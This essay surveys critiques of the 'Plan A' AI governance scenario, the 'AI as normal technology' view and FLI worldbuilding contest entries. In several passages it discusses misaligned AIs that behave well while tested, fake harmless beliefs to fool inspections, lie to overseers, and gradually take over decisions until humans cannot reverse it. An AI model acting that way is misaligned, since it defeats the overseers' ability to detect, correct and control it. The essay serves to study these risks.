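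The 2040 figure is fragile because it applies a rule of thumb across four tenfold increases in compute. If each increase only doubled the speed, the explosion would take about three weeks. Extra chips also can't speed up some work, such as an experiment that has to run for a week. If such waiting made up a tenth of the original year, the explosion would take at least five weeks. The project's estimate may already allow for some of this, since it assumes that ten times the compute gives only five times the speed. But even five weeks would leave governments very little time to react.

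Forbidden methods accumulate under Plan A, as compute does. Companies must publish their methods, including those that governments then forbid, so a country that breaks the deal can adopt all the forbidden methods at once. This openness spreads power among companies, but it also increases the number of projects that could start an intelligence explosion. A government that fears another project will start one has a reason to start its own first.

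Davidson says how much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. If an intelligence explosion is already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, a faster one can't make things much worse. But if the risk of extinction is 10 per cent, and a shortage of compute would prevent an explosion without a deal, then a failed Plan A could create a new danger. However, people would enter the later explosion with years of additional alignment research. They also would not have to run it at full speed, though in a race they would be under pressure to.

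### Whether anyone would destroy the data centres

Davidson had raised the problem in comments on a draft, and his published criticism is mostly about Plan A's answer to it, mutually assured compute destruction.

American and Chinese chips each need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. In principle, either side can cut the other off as soon as it detects a violation. But if detection took a week, half of a two-week intelligence explosion would be over, and the violator could have copied its weights and methods elsewhere. It might also have disabled the cutoff mechanism or sent troops to defend its data centres. Davidson suggests keeping each country's forces away from its own data centres, and training AIs everywhere to refuse to search for weaknesses in the inspection system. He admits that the second idea is awkward, because people strengthening the system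 also have to search for weaknesses.

He is most worried that a country would be able to destroy the data centres but choose not to. Nuclear deterrence keeps the peace because each side holds back for fear of retaliation, but Plan A fails if the injured side holds back. If America cheats, China can destroy America's data centres and lose its own, or keep its own and join the race. Destroying the data centres would also not be enough, because chip factories and robots could quickly replace them. Those would have to be destroyed too, and by then they would make up most of the physical economy.

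Forethought's figures also imply that the threat of mutual destruction favours America. By 2040 America has 35 per cent of the world's compute and China 20 per cent. But each country also keeps a stock of chips in storage, safe from destruction, in proportion to what it had before the deal. America has 80 per cent of these chips and China 8 per cent. Mutual destruction would therefore reduce China's compute from more than half of America's to a tenth of it, whichever country had broken the deal. America never cheats in the main story, so China never has to decide whether to punish a violation on these terms.

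As a possible fix, Davidson proposes having highly reliable AIs bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. Leaders would then have no chance to hesitate. But governments might have to trust these AIs with the world economy years before the handover, while researchers were still working on alignment, and a false alarm could be ruinous.

Davidson leans towards the opposite order, which starts by banning new data centres and chip factories and letting software improve slowly. One drawback is that software progress would probably push companies towards neuralese sooner, whereas plenty of compute lets them run very large models that reason in readable English. Better software may also leak to hidden projects. His main argument is that this order is easier to reverse. Countries can build data centres later if neuralese turns out to be too dangerous,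 but few people will want to tear down data centres that are already making them rich, even if it turns out that they can't be destroyed quickly.

The measures for reversing progress resolve Davidson's objection only if governments detect cheating within hours or days and then act at once, accepting enormous losses. Larsen had already said that the new data centres should be built only if verification and destruction would be reliable. Davidson doubts that these conditions would be met, and nobody has yet shown that they would. Still, he is sympathetic to Plan A as a whole. He isn't sure which order is safer, and his impression is that the authors aren't either.

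A more recent proposal from two of the authors would leave less unused capacity for a race. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest that companies use at most 15 per cent of their compute to make AI more capable, with auditors checking how they divide it. They estimate that starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year, and say governments should use that year to set up Plan A or a shutdown. In their example, a company starts out using 64 per cent of its compute for such work. If the cap failed, that company could roughly quadruple its effort overnight, not counting anything it had built in the meantime, which is a much smaller jump than the hundredfold increase of 2033.

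### Who decides what is allowed

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), objects that the AI Futures Project has described only half a deal. The plan covers in great detail how governments monitor compute and can destroy it, but has almost nothing on how they settle disagreements about which uses to permit.

1a3orn's example comes from the scenario's 2031, when a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let a model pick up new skills while people use it. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban because they judge models by tests before release, and this kind of model would keep changing afterwards. The dispute reaches the American president and Xi Jinping, who bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban if America adopts one too. More generally, countries ban whatever most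 of them consider unsafe, with each country's opinion weighted by its bargaining power.

Governments can already argue with each other without a treaty. An agreement is supposed to narrow what they argue about, as the World Trade Organization's procedure for settling disputes does. 1a3orn doubts that countries would let a rival cripple their economies without knowing what happens between the first complaint and the destruction of the data centres, and asks whether the plan is for "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Bargaining power also doesn't make decisions wise, yet the countries in the deal repeatedly choose well in the story. For example, they pause at the right moment and keep publicly released AIs bad at AI research.

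Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and still thought it had chosen well. He said he would gladly accept a better procedure and that the team might work on one later. He also argued that public research and mutual destruction would improve on the present situation even if countries had to muddle through each dispute.

1a3orn answered that the lack of procedures would make governments less likely to sign. To reduce a vague risk from AI, they would be accepting a definite one from their main rival, which might destroy everyone's compute for other reasons. China might do it to gain an advantage if it worked out that its economy depends less on chips than America's, or an unstable president might do it on a whim. Nuclear powers can detect incoming missiles with radar, but the warning of an intelligence explosion could come from a panel of experts who disagree.

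1a3orn fears that a government would destroy the data centres for the wrong reason, while Davidson fears that it would fail to destroy them even when it had good reason to. Both fears are reasonable if the evidence is ambiguous, because a leader can then find an expert who supports acting or waiting, whichever the leader prefers. A dispute procedure could help by fixing in advance what counts as a violation and who investigates it.

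Kokotajlo is right that governments are more likely to settle a dispute if they can see each other's research than if they work in secret and have to guess. But this doesn't explain why they would sign a deal, and China's agreement is supposed to be one of the story's predictions, so 1a3orn's argument is stronger on this point. Kokotajlo was more convincing about how badly China would need a deal, since whichever country is falling behind has more reason to want one, and 1a3orn accepted that.

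Plan A promises that customers' conversations stay private, but 1a3orn points out that inspectors' equipment would give governments physical access to nearly everything people do with AI. The plan allows the equivalent of only 100,000 H100s worldwide to run with a full privacy guarantee, under which companies must keep no record of users' conversations. Another 100 million can run with a weaker, probabilistic guarantee, and 100 billion with none. If companies filled all three quotas, about one part in a million of the compute would carry the full guarantee, and 99.9 per cent would carry none.

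Kokotajlo replied that privacy would be worse under the alternatives, except perhaps a shutdown. He also made a large concession, saying that Plan A would still work fairly well with much more private use and without its ban on publishing the weights of advanced models. When another reader objected that terrorists would use such weights to engineer pandemics, the team agreed that they probably would eventually, but suggested that defences built in the early 2030s might hold for long enough. The team's reply did not address the ban's other purpose, which is to keep such weights from hidden projects.

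1a3orn's position also narrowed after a commenter pointed out that governments can in theory already monitor conversations with models on large companies' servers. The argument then turned to people and small firms running open models themselves. 1a3orn thought governments would probably ban this anyway, but saw no reason to stop fighting to keep it legal.

### Hopes mixed with forecasts

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped criticise and improve the plan while the team was writing it, called his critique "Selective Optimism". As Zvi summarises it, Ngo regards Plan A as an optimistic forecast, which makes it hard to tell which parts people should aim for and which are there for realism. Larsen responded by pointing to the supplement that separates the two. Zvi thinks the problem has no good solution, because anyone who tells a story has to choose one path and balance hopes against realism.

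The supplement helps, but decisions that countries make together are difficult to sort into hopes and forecasts. The pause in the mid-2030s needs both America and China, but the story stipulates good judgement only for America, so America's decision to pause is a hope and China's is a forecast. 1a3orn had the same difficulty with Kokotajlo's remark that having several real democracies in the deal would be a safeguard against dictatorship. It was unclear whether transparency and mutual destruction would produce the democracies' influence or whether that influence was a bonus the world might not get. China could be expected to object to any system in which democracies can outvote it. Ngo's complaint therefore still applies, though it is more about how to read the plan than about whether to follow it.

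Ngo also disliked the framing of a race with China. Larsen replied that people in Washington already talk this way. Ngo also wanted a slower handover, and the authors agree with him on that.

Ngo also suggested removing the dates, so that readers would not fixate on 2040. But the dates helped another reader, who largely endorses the plan, find a weak point. Under the plan, people make deals with misaligned AIs in 2035 as a third line of defence, but lie detectors for AIs become reliable only in 2037. For two years, people therefore have no reliable way to tell whether an AI intends to keep its side of a deal. The same reader puts the chance that lie detection will work in time at about 70 per cent.

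This reader's other doubts were smaller. Growth might be 30 to 60 per cent a year instead of more than 80. Countries would argue over what counts as a robot before they could cap the number, so they should settle that separately to avoid delaying the main deal. The cap starts in 2032, a year after this reader expects a large shock to employment. The plan could accommodate changes like these fairly easily, but the gap between the deals and the lie detectors needs to be fixed.

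### Warnings that leaders explain away

Even good inspections only produce evidence, which somebody has to interpret. A gap in the chip count could be a bookkeeping error or a hidden project. A safety case could be sound, or officials could have approved it because they badly wanted the project to succeed. Plan A's own supplement on how the plan could fail acknowledges this problem. It describes stories in which the monitoring works but people don't act on it properly: regulators defer too much to companies, decision-makers underestimate risks, and a leader decides to race ahead and dares the others to stop him.

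A defender of Plan A can answer that the plan relies on incentives rather than good character. This answer is reasonable for chips, which inspectors can count, but weaker for a safety case that experts dispute. One critic proposes a published standard of conduct for leaders, including a duty to tell the truth even when it harms their interests. That seems unlikely to achieve much, because a leader who can explain away an alarm can also explain away a breach of the standard.

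In his response to the plan, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested that people who disagree about AI decide in advance which events would make them more open to a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25 per cent. An official who ignored the warning would then have to break an earlier promise in public. Zvi likes the idea in theory but notes that people have already crossed many supposed red lines in AI with almost no hesitation. Plan A's open research would at least let outsiders challenge a bad excuse for ignoring the warning, though it couldn't force anyone to listen.

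### Too many unlikely steps

Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the six scenarios of 2022, first thought Plan A was unrealistic because "too many low probability things have to go right" for it to work. He later decided this meant that the problem was very hard and that Plan A was the best plan available. Tyler John had the same reaction but still wants "more nimble plans", and is helping to build the verification technology in the meantime.

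A plan can be improbable because the problem is hard and still be the best one available. If ten independent steps each have an 80 per cent chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is about 11 per cent, which is within the range the authors give for Plan A being adopted. The case for Plan A depends on whether the alternatives have fewer unlikely steps or have only been described in less detail, and on whether a half-finished Plan A would still be useful. John's wish for a nimbler plan is sensible either way, because a plan with several routes to the same goal can survive the failure of a step.

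### Which criticisms needed the detail

Most of the public reaction to Plan A could have come from reading a one-page summary. Zvi expected people to reduce the plan to about five points, and most of the common objections he lists require no more detail than that: America or China would never agree, the slowdown is too slow or too fast, superintelligence isn't coming anyway. Hobbhahn's first reaction required only a list of the steps. The worry that leaders would ignore evidence applies to any treaty with inspectors, although Plan A's supplement gave good examples of it.

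A summary would reveal part of Davidson's objection, since anyone told that compute keeps growing while software stands still could see a problem. But readers need the growth rates to see how large it might be, and the figures for stored chips to see that China has less reason than America to carry out its threat. The privacy quotas and the two-year wait for lie detectors also appear only in the details. Ngo's objection would hardly arise with a summary, because it concerns a drawback of telling the story at length.

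A reader of a summary could ask who settles disputes, and the authors could reply that they had left this out to save space. They can't say that about the 2031 episode, which is detailed enough to show that the plan itself has this gap.

This supports Larsen's view that plans are more likely to hide contradictions if nobody has gamed them out, but it is weaker support for writing plans as stories. Davidson's growth rates and the privacy quotas could have appeared in an ordinary technical report. The narrative mattered more for the shouting match and the early deals with AIs, because there the authors had to say what happens next.

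## Stories in which the world muddles through without a plan

Many people who expect advanced AI to go well have no plan like Plan A and don't think anybody needs one. They expect companies, regulators, courts and users to notice problems and fix them, as they did with earlier technologies. Karnofsky allowed for an outcome like this in his low-effort success story but thought it would depend partly on luck. Others are more confident because they think societies are good at correcting errors that planners often fail to foresee.

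### The normal-technology view

The best-known case for this position is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform the world over decades while people stay in charge of it, and they think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word does not mean minor, and they write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that it does not mean "mundane or predictable" either.

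Their argument starts from the difference between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them. A hospital can't reorganise overnight, even if a better model appears that quickly. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings and their workers' jobs around production lines.

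Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. A sepsis prediction tool made by the company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, and that information can't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the disease.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will leave people far behind. They note that people have always used tools to increase their power over their surroundings, and they expect people working with AI to remain about as capable as AI alone in most work that matters. To make this testable, they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Persuading somebody to make a small charitable gift would not be a good test of the second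 prediction, because people often give willingly.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they want to keep AI from gaining dangerous amounts of power. Many safety researchers instead assume that very capable AI will gain power, and therefore try to give it the right goals.

### The normal-technology route, step by step

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay sets out a worldview and is not a story, but it contains enough to put the expected events in order:

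1. Researchers invent more capable methods, perhaps very quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor put few safeguards here, because they think both the benefits and the risks come mainly from deployment.
2. Companies build products and try them first where mistakes are cheap. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important. At this stage, the main safeguard is that unreliable products lose money.
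3. Reliable products move into work such as driving and medicine, where regulators can withdraw permission. Cruise, a driverless car company, lost its licence and fell behind its more careful rival Waymo.
4. AI takes over more tasks, and people spend more of their time specifying what they want and supervising the result. Auditors examine the systems, automatic cut-outs stop them when they misbehave, and each system gets only the access its task requires.
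5. Attacks and accidents happen anyway. Defences outside the model, such as email filters and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, limit the damage.

Alignment plays a small part in this. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment training is useful for making chatbots less offensive, but a model asked to write a persuasive email can't determine whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. They acknowledge that a system might behave well only until it has enough power to do otherwise, and they call this an engineering problem. Developers can examine the system's internals and use other AIs to detect deception, and the defences outside the model remain if that fails.

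The route needs no treaty and no company with a safe lead, and one regulator can fail while others succeed. It still depends on luck, though less visibly than the 2022 accident scenario. Early failures have to be common enough to teach people something and small enough to survive, and defence can't become too much harder than attack. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan recall that when malware first spread from computer to computer, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Defenders recovered, but Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect the AI transition to be smooth by default either.

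Muddling through also takes a lot of coordination, though of an ordinary kind. Hospitals, schools, power grids and small government agencies all need better defences, which means new laws, larger budgets and agencies that share information quickly. The 2026 essay admits that the American government is not known for doing these things well and that its efforts so far have been "underwhelming". Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides with the same title as the first essay, was more optimistic about readiness for catastrophic risks: "We have work to do but we're on track." By November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) called resilience the most neglected defence and said that adaptation would require "dramatic institutional change". Such reform may not happen by itself.

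This route is meant to work without verified alignment, but it can't avoid the alignment problem completely. In the second and third steps, people come to trust products that have a good record. This catches systems that are incompetent or take instructions too literally, because they will fail early. But a misaligned system that understands it is being tested could still have an excellent record. Limits on access would still help, whatever the system's goals, as long as somebody enforces them.

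The Hugging Face break-in is a problem for this account because it happened during testing, the stage where this route has the fewest safeguards. But OpenAI disclosed the break-in and Congress responded quickly, which is how error correction is supposed to work.

### Krier's objections to Plan A

Séb Krier reaches a similar conclusion because he distrusts planning. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes and answers each of his nine objections. Krier writes that governments normally draft strategies that leave their options open, whereas a step-by-step plan for something as large as AI and the economy becomes central planning. He is willing to prepare for the future, but thinks Plan A "bakes in too much" and leaves little room for trial and error. He also distrusts the story format, because a writer who fixes the assumptions can steer a scenario towards the outcome they favour, and the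 detail makes it seem more coherent than it is.

Krier thinks people learn about a technology by developing it, and that they would understand today's systems far less well if they had paused at GPT-2, a language model from 2019. He thinks the usual trial and error is the best approach to AI, except for a narrow set of risks, such as biosecurity, that justify precautions.

The AI Futures Project replies that Plan A allows more trial and error, because it gives companies ten extra years to experiment and lets everyone see the results. In a race, companies would have a few months at most to try alignment methods before handing the work to their AIs. The project agrees about GPT-2, and says this is why its plan does not call for an immediate pause. It also disputes that a writer can easily make a scenario favour any outcome. The team often had to drop ideas it liked because they conflicted with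 other parts of the plan.

The reply is convincing about time but weaker on how much Plan A fixes in advance, because governments would have to stop training worldwide and build an inspection system before they could learn how well either works. One commenter made a similar point about compulsory publication of research, which could be a way to learn more and still be a very large change to make at the start. However, a member of the team told another reader that the plan does not depend on total transparency and that milder versions would also fit it. The plan also leaves countries to settle their disputes case by case, as Kokotajlo told 1a3orn, so it relies on improvisation more than Krier suggests.

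Krier's objection about state power is harder to answer. He writes that past horrors came more often from governments than from commerce, and that Plan A's inspections are designed to catch countries breaking the deal, not governments abusing their new powers. The project replies that an American president can already take control of a company under the Defense Production Act or block a model with export controls. Inspections would let the public and foreign governments see what the US government can already see. But a commenter pointed out that invoking emergency powers uses up a president's political capital, and courts may object. Permanent monitoring equipment would be easier to misuse than emergency powers, even if publishing the data discouraged some abuses.

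On other points the two sides barely engage with each other. Krier asks what would happen to Taiwan, which the reply does not address. He calls the plan "'de facto' nationalisation", and the project answers that the companies stay private. Several readers thought the project was treating disagreements as misrepresentations, and one wrote that the reply's angry tone had made them think better of Krier.

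### Cooperation through bargaining

Krier finds it unimaginative that in Plan A, AI cures cancer but governments still rely on top-down controls. He would prefer "polycentric, competitive, or distributed institutions", in which many bodies make decisions instead of one. Supporters of this approach have sketched how AI could make such institutions work. They assume that AI improves quickly but without a sudden leap, and that several companies remain close competitors for at least a few years.

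1. AI representatives make agreements cheaper. Suppose a company wants to build a noisy data centre beside a town of 5,000 households. Nobody can negotiate with each household today. If every household had an AI that understood its wishes, the company could offer some people money and others sound insulation, or discover that moving the cooling fans would satisfy nearly everyone.
2. Secure hardware and sensors show whether each party has kept its word, so people can make deals with strangers.
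3. Groups that cooperate well become richer and spend part of the gains on shared defences against pandemics and cyberattacks.
4. Joining such a group becomes more attractive than attacking it, even for AIs much more powerful than any person.

At first, competition between companies prevents anyone from dominating. Later, shared defences and the AIs' own interests prevent it, since war would leave the AIs worse off than trade.

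The supporters expect today's training methods to produce AIs that are essentially aligned, and want oversight tools to catch the remaining mistakes. The route requires the most powerful AIs to be well disposed enough to cooperate, and each representative to bargain for its own client. A household could easily check whether the company had moved the fans, but it couldn't easily tell whether its AI had settled for less than it could have got, so the oversight tools would have to detect that.

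Each deal benefits everyone who signs it, so this story requires less unusual coordination than a treaty between rivals would. Shared defences are harder to fund, because everyone would rather someone else paid. Bargaining also doesn't make the outcome fair, since people who start with more have more to trade. The story relies most on luck in assuming that nobody gets far enough ahead to ignore the bargains, and its supporters accept that they might need a different plan if takeoff were fast.

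### An ending without a route

*What Success Might Look Like* describes only the outcome of the transition. Alice runs a company whose superintelligence, SuperMind, exists in billions of copies. One copy, Bob, is her assistant. He spends the night turning research she could never follow into demonstrations, so that she can make the important decisions the next day. A human liaison officer, Charlie, also questions Bob and gives him feedback.

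Charlie could not catch Bob lying, so AIs from other companies have to, and the world stays safe only if most of them are honest. Human control also depends on people like Alice continuing to do difficult work, even though the AIs could manage without her for a long time. If everyone stopped paying attention, the system would eventually fail.

When the story begins, a global institution already sets the core values of nearly all powerful AIs, and nobody is planning a war. The author assumes that people have solved the technical and political problems, and offers the result as a goal, not "a roadmap to achieving it". Researchers can use it to ask whether a project would bring such a world closer. When a commenter warned against supposing something that might be false, the author replied that imagining a solution is one way to find out whether a problem has one. The reply is reasonable, but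 it gives no reason to expect that a world muddling through without a plan would end up with such an institution.

### Whether adaptation needs a plan

The best argument against demanding a step-by-step account is that nobody could have written one for earlier successes. Narayanan and Kapoor think somebody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but could not have predicted electricity or computers. Internet security also improved without one. Companies paid people to report vulnerabilities, made browsers safer and automated their testing. Defenders made good use of freely available tools that could find weaknesses on a scale no person could match.

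Planners arguably also have more to justify than people who want to carry on as before. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state should not restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2026 essay therefore asks people who want extraordinary powers over AI to specify the limits, such as whether they would ban open models, require approval for every release, or stop researchers from moving abroad.

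A supporter of Plan A can reply that muddling through also exposes people to risks they never agreed to. Astral Codex Ten presents Plan A as a "floor" for comparing other proposals. If a politician proposes to ban data centres or retrain workers, voters can ask where the proposal leads and whether that would be as good as Plan A. Zvi thinks muddling through is a bad strategy, but says even people who choose it should work out their next options.

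Trial and error works if people can see their mistakes and undo them before the next one makes things worse. Zvi describes how both conditions could fail without any AI tricking or attacking anyone. Companies and governments hand more decisions to AIs because those that don't will fall behind. Each handover looks like a success to whoever makes it, so they see no reason to stop, and once the AIs are in charge nobody can reverse the handovers.

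Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to resist poorly controlled AI, because it makes too many errors to be good business. That seems right for errors that cost the company money. But they also discuss social media, where market pressure was arguably not enough and regulators were slow. Researchers still dispute how much harm the recommendation algorithms have done. The example shows that adaptation works much less well when the damage is hard to trace to the product.

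Krier's exception for biosecurity follows the same logic, since nobody can recall an engineered virus once it is released. He and the AI Futures Project both accept that some dangers require precautions in advance, but they disagree about whether advanced AI is one of them.

People who expect the world to adapt need to explain how it would do so, though I don't think they need a year-by-year story. They should say which signs would reveal a serious error, who would see them, who could stop the system and how long that would take. Suppose it takes six months to find and fix a new kind of failure. Companies that replace their models every two years have time for four rounds of correction per model, but if they replace them every two months, three new models will have arrived by the time the first repair is finished.

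Narayanan and Kapoor provide part of this account. They want companies to report incidents, governments to protect whistleblowers and build early warning systems, and researchers to track how fast people adopt new AI applications. They also want policymakers to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than expected, but they don't specify what evidence should trigger the change or what policymakers should do instead.

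### How capable AI will become

This gap matters little if AI stays close to human ability and spreads slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor say they need not look further ahead because they reject a fast takeoff, so readers who expect a fast takeoff have no reason to accept the shorter story.

A member of the Plan A team wrote that nearly all the dispute with Krier stems from disagreement over whether superintelligence is real. Another commenter disagreed, because someone can expect superintelligence and still think it will spread slowly or leave people with jobs. Krier himself says he doubts that great capability has to come as a single entity with drives of its own, though the Plan A team says its scenario contains many AIs with different goals.

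Zvi agrees that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A. Buterin is unsure which world he lives in, so he supports defences that help in both, such as secure hardware and protection against pandemics. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend similar measures. The two camps disagree about policies that help in one world and hurt in the other. For example, releasing open models makes society less dependent on a few companies, but it could make a dangerous superintelligence impossible to contain.

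AI's slow effects so far can't settle whether it is a normal technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts that AI's impacts may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes it continuous with earlier technologies. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) himself now considers the normal-technology theory correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through AI systems improving themselves, although he doesn't think any achievement in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work.

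If AI research sped up, slow adoption in hospitals and factories would still protect people for a while. But AI companies also use AI, and they already let it write much of their code. They can use a new model in their own research without waiting for a medical regulator or rebuilding a factory. The first organisations to hand over important decisions to AI could therefore be the ones building the next generation of it.

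## Worldbuilding contests that asked for good futures with AI

*What Success Might Look Like* described a good ending but left others to work out how to reach it. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tries to reduce the risks of powerful technologies, specified a good ending and offered prizes for the best accounts of how the world could get there.

### The 2022 contest

In *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, the Future of Life Institute asked for worlds that were plausible, aspirational and consistent with seven ground rules. Under these rules, the year is 2045 and AGI has existed for at least five years. Technology is advancing rapidly, and AI is transforming one sector after another. The United States, the European Union and China have kept an uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising quickly. The world has avoided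 major wars and other global disasters, is not a dystopia, and has good prospects.

Each entry in the Future of Life Institute's contest needed a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with two events and one statistic for each year. It also needed two short stories about a day in somebody's life, answers to a set of questions, and an original piece of art, video or music. The best entry won $20,000, two runners-up won $10,000 each, and the smallest prizes were $1,000. According to the institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, 352 people took part, in 144 teams from 44 countries. The institute chose 20 finalists and invited the public to comment on them before announcing the winners. Entries closed in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out.

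Entrants answering the question about safety had to suppose that AGI had existed for years and that people were still alive. They then had fewer than 250 words to answer "how has your world ensured that AGI has remained safe and controlled", with the qualification "at least so far". They had up to 500 words for a question about who makes national decisions in America, Europe and China.

### How four winning worlds kept AI safe

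Mako Yass, a programmer from Auckland, won first prize with "To Light". In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* podcast, he said he assumes that a machine learning system will one day, quite suddenly, start choosing its own strategies, and that people will not get a second try if they have made a mistake by then. In his world, researchers therefore learn to decode how an AI stores its knowledge. They can then ask it questions without the AI detecting this, such as whether people will still exist 50 years after its release.

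If the AI predicts human extinction, frightened governments form a worldwide alliance that every advanced AI laboratory has to join. Its members work together in secure virtual spaces and build a safe AGI.

The inspection can expose a misaligned AI but can't confirm that an AI is aligned. A system that expected inspection might hide its plans and fake a harmless set of beliefs for the researchers to find. Yass has acknowledged this and does not know how to prevent it. He argues that the method only has to work some of the time, because one clear confession could be enough to alarm the world's leaders. Suppose an inspection has a 30 per cent chance of exposing a misaligned system. Independent inspections of five such systems would then expose at least one about 83 per cent of the time, which is a good rate for raising an alarm. But any single misaligned system would pass 70 per cent of the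 time, so the alliance could not use the same inspection to approve its own AGI. Yass explains much less about how the alliance confirms that its own AGI is aligned.

"Peace Through Prophecy" shared second place. In *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, Wagner summarises his own entry as a world in which governments learn to make wiser decisions and then apply that ability to AI. It starts in 2024, when China encourages local governments to automate their paperwork. Some also combine AI with prediction markets, in which people bet on what a policy will achieve. Other countries see their success and copy them.

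In 2038, American and Chinese military AIs react to each other's moves in the South China Sea, and for about a day each country believes the other is invading. Diplomats calm things down. Two years later, the major powers merge their leading AI projects into one international programme, control the supply of chips and suppress advanced research elsewhere.

The near-war has everything that a useful warning shot needs, including the luck that nobody starts shooting. But it happens because the AIs react to each other too fast, not because they are misaligned, so governments might well have banned AI from military command and left the laboratories alone. Wagner's explanation is that they respond better because they now have prediction markets and AI analysts, which point them to alignment. The story therefore depends on the governance reforms, and Wagner has admitted to making their adoption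 look effortless. Alignment is still unsolved in 2045. The programme releases slightly superhuman systems with strict limits and keeps its most advanced designs in secure laboratories.

The other second prize went to "Core Central", by seven researchers from two Cambridge centres that study AI and existential risk. In their scenario, a single AGI, divided into thousands of semi-independent parts, advises governments around the world. Countries join because earlier members are doing well, and by 2045 they are about to vote on forming a world government. One team member told the Future of Life Institute that the world has only one AGI because two with slightly different values might come into conflict, with people caught in the middle.

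Having only one AGI removes the danger of rival AGIs, but it leaves nobody able to resist if that AGI is misaligned. The team member hoped for checks and balances in which people restrain the AI and the AI restrains the worst in people. He also suggested that the AI might take unpopular steps to move society towards its own longer view. A misaligned AI would have reason to do this too, so citizens would need some way to tell whether theirs was aligned.

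"Hall of Mirrors", a third-place entry by Michael Vassar and two colleagues, mostly avoids the alignment problem. DeepMind has the world's only AGI, called Siren, and keeps it in quarantine. Siren is allowed to write music and books on a few approved subjects, and the company monitors even people who have only listened to the music. Everyone else uses narrower AI, which does most intellectual work but can't pursue large plans of its own. High computing costs and political quarrels have left hardly any money for AGI research elsewhere, so the world doesn't need a treaty to stop it.

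| World | Prize | How people keep AI safe | International cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| To Light | First | Inspections reveal the danger; the method of alignment stays largely unexplained | A worldwide alliance that every advanced laboratory must join |
| Peace Through Prophecy | Second | Institutions limit AI while researchers keep working on alignment | A treaty that merges the leading projects and suppresses others |
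| Core Central | Second | Mostly assumed; people and one AGI keep each other in check | Nearly all countries share one AGI and are close to a world government |
| Hall of Mirrors | Third | Quarantine for the only AGI, limited systems for everyone else | Very little; rivals lack money and interest |

None of these worlds, as described, has a test that an aligned AGI would pass and a deceptive one would fail. Three of the four also need more international cooperation than *AI 2040* does, since that plan lets countries keep their own companies and regulators.

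Some other entrants named a solution. The Harmonic AGI Team's *Team Harmonic AGI's Answers* credits "Unity Logic", a master algorithm introduced in 2022 that turns AI development away from speed and money and towards harmony. *Timeline to 2045* (dw2, 2022) relies on a global safety project built around principles from a book. These principles at least exist, so readers can look them up and dispute them. But they would help only if laboratories followed them, and the laboratories would still have to find out whether the resulting AI was aligned.

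### What a compulsory happy ending did to the answers

Daniel Kokotajlo warned about the contest's design in a comment on the institute's launch post. He accepted that the futures should be good, but worried that entrants would assume easy alignment, slow takeoff and early warnings because these make a good future more likely, even though nobody can choose them. Anyone who used the stories as a guide would then be planning for a world that did not exist.

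Kokotajlo compared it to asking people in January 2020 for optimistic stories about COVID-19. They would have written about a less infectious virus, better masks and a more obedient public. A government inspired by these stories might have chosen lockdowns harsh enough to damage the economy but too mild to control the disease. He thought the institute should tell entrants to begin with a realistic world and then show which actions improve it. The actions could be extremely difficult, since people can still aim at a difficult goal, but wishful thinking about the background facts would count as cheating.

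Anthony Aguirre, one of the organisers, agreed that stories are more useful when things go well because of what people do rather than because of luck. He said the institute would consider adjusting the rules. According to a note added to the launch post in January 2022, the ground rules were meant to make entrants work out how to avoid wars, catastrophes and sudden shifts of power. The note contained no instruction to use realistic assumptions about alignment.

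The ground rules already assumed some luck. Several commenters expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, and thought no plausible story could keep America, Europe and China in balance five years after AGI. Aguirre replied that a fast takeoff was not guaranteed, and cited the forecasting site Metaculus, which gave about a 20 per cent chance that takeoff would last more than five years. That is likely enough for an interesting scenario, but it means every entrant started from a fairly unlikely world, even by the organisers' own figure.

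Vassar, the main writer of the prize-winning entry "Hall of Mirrors", told the Future of Life Institute that he expected people to survive because he expected AGI to develop much more slowly than it does in the story. The contest rules required AGI by 2040, which ruled out his actual grounds for optimism. He thought the path in the story would almost certainly end in disaster, so he had to invent a world that handles early AGI carefully enough to survive, and he called the result "extremely contrived".

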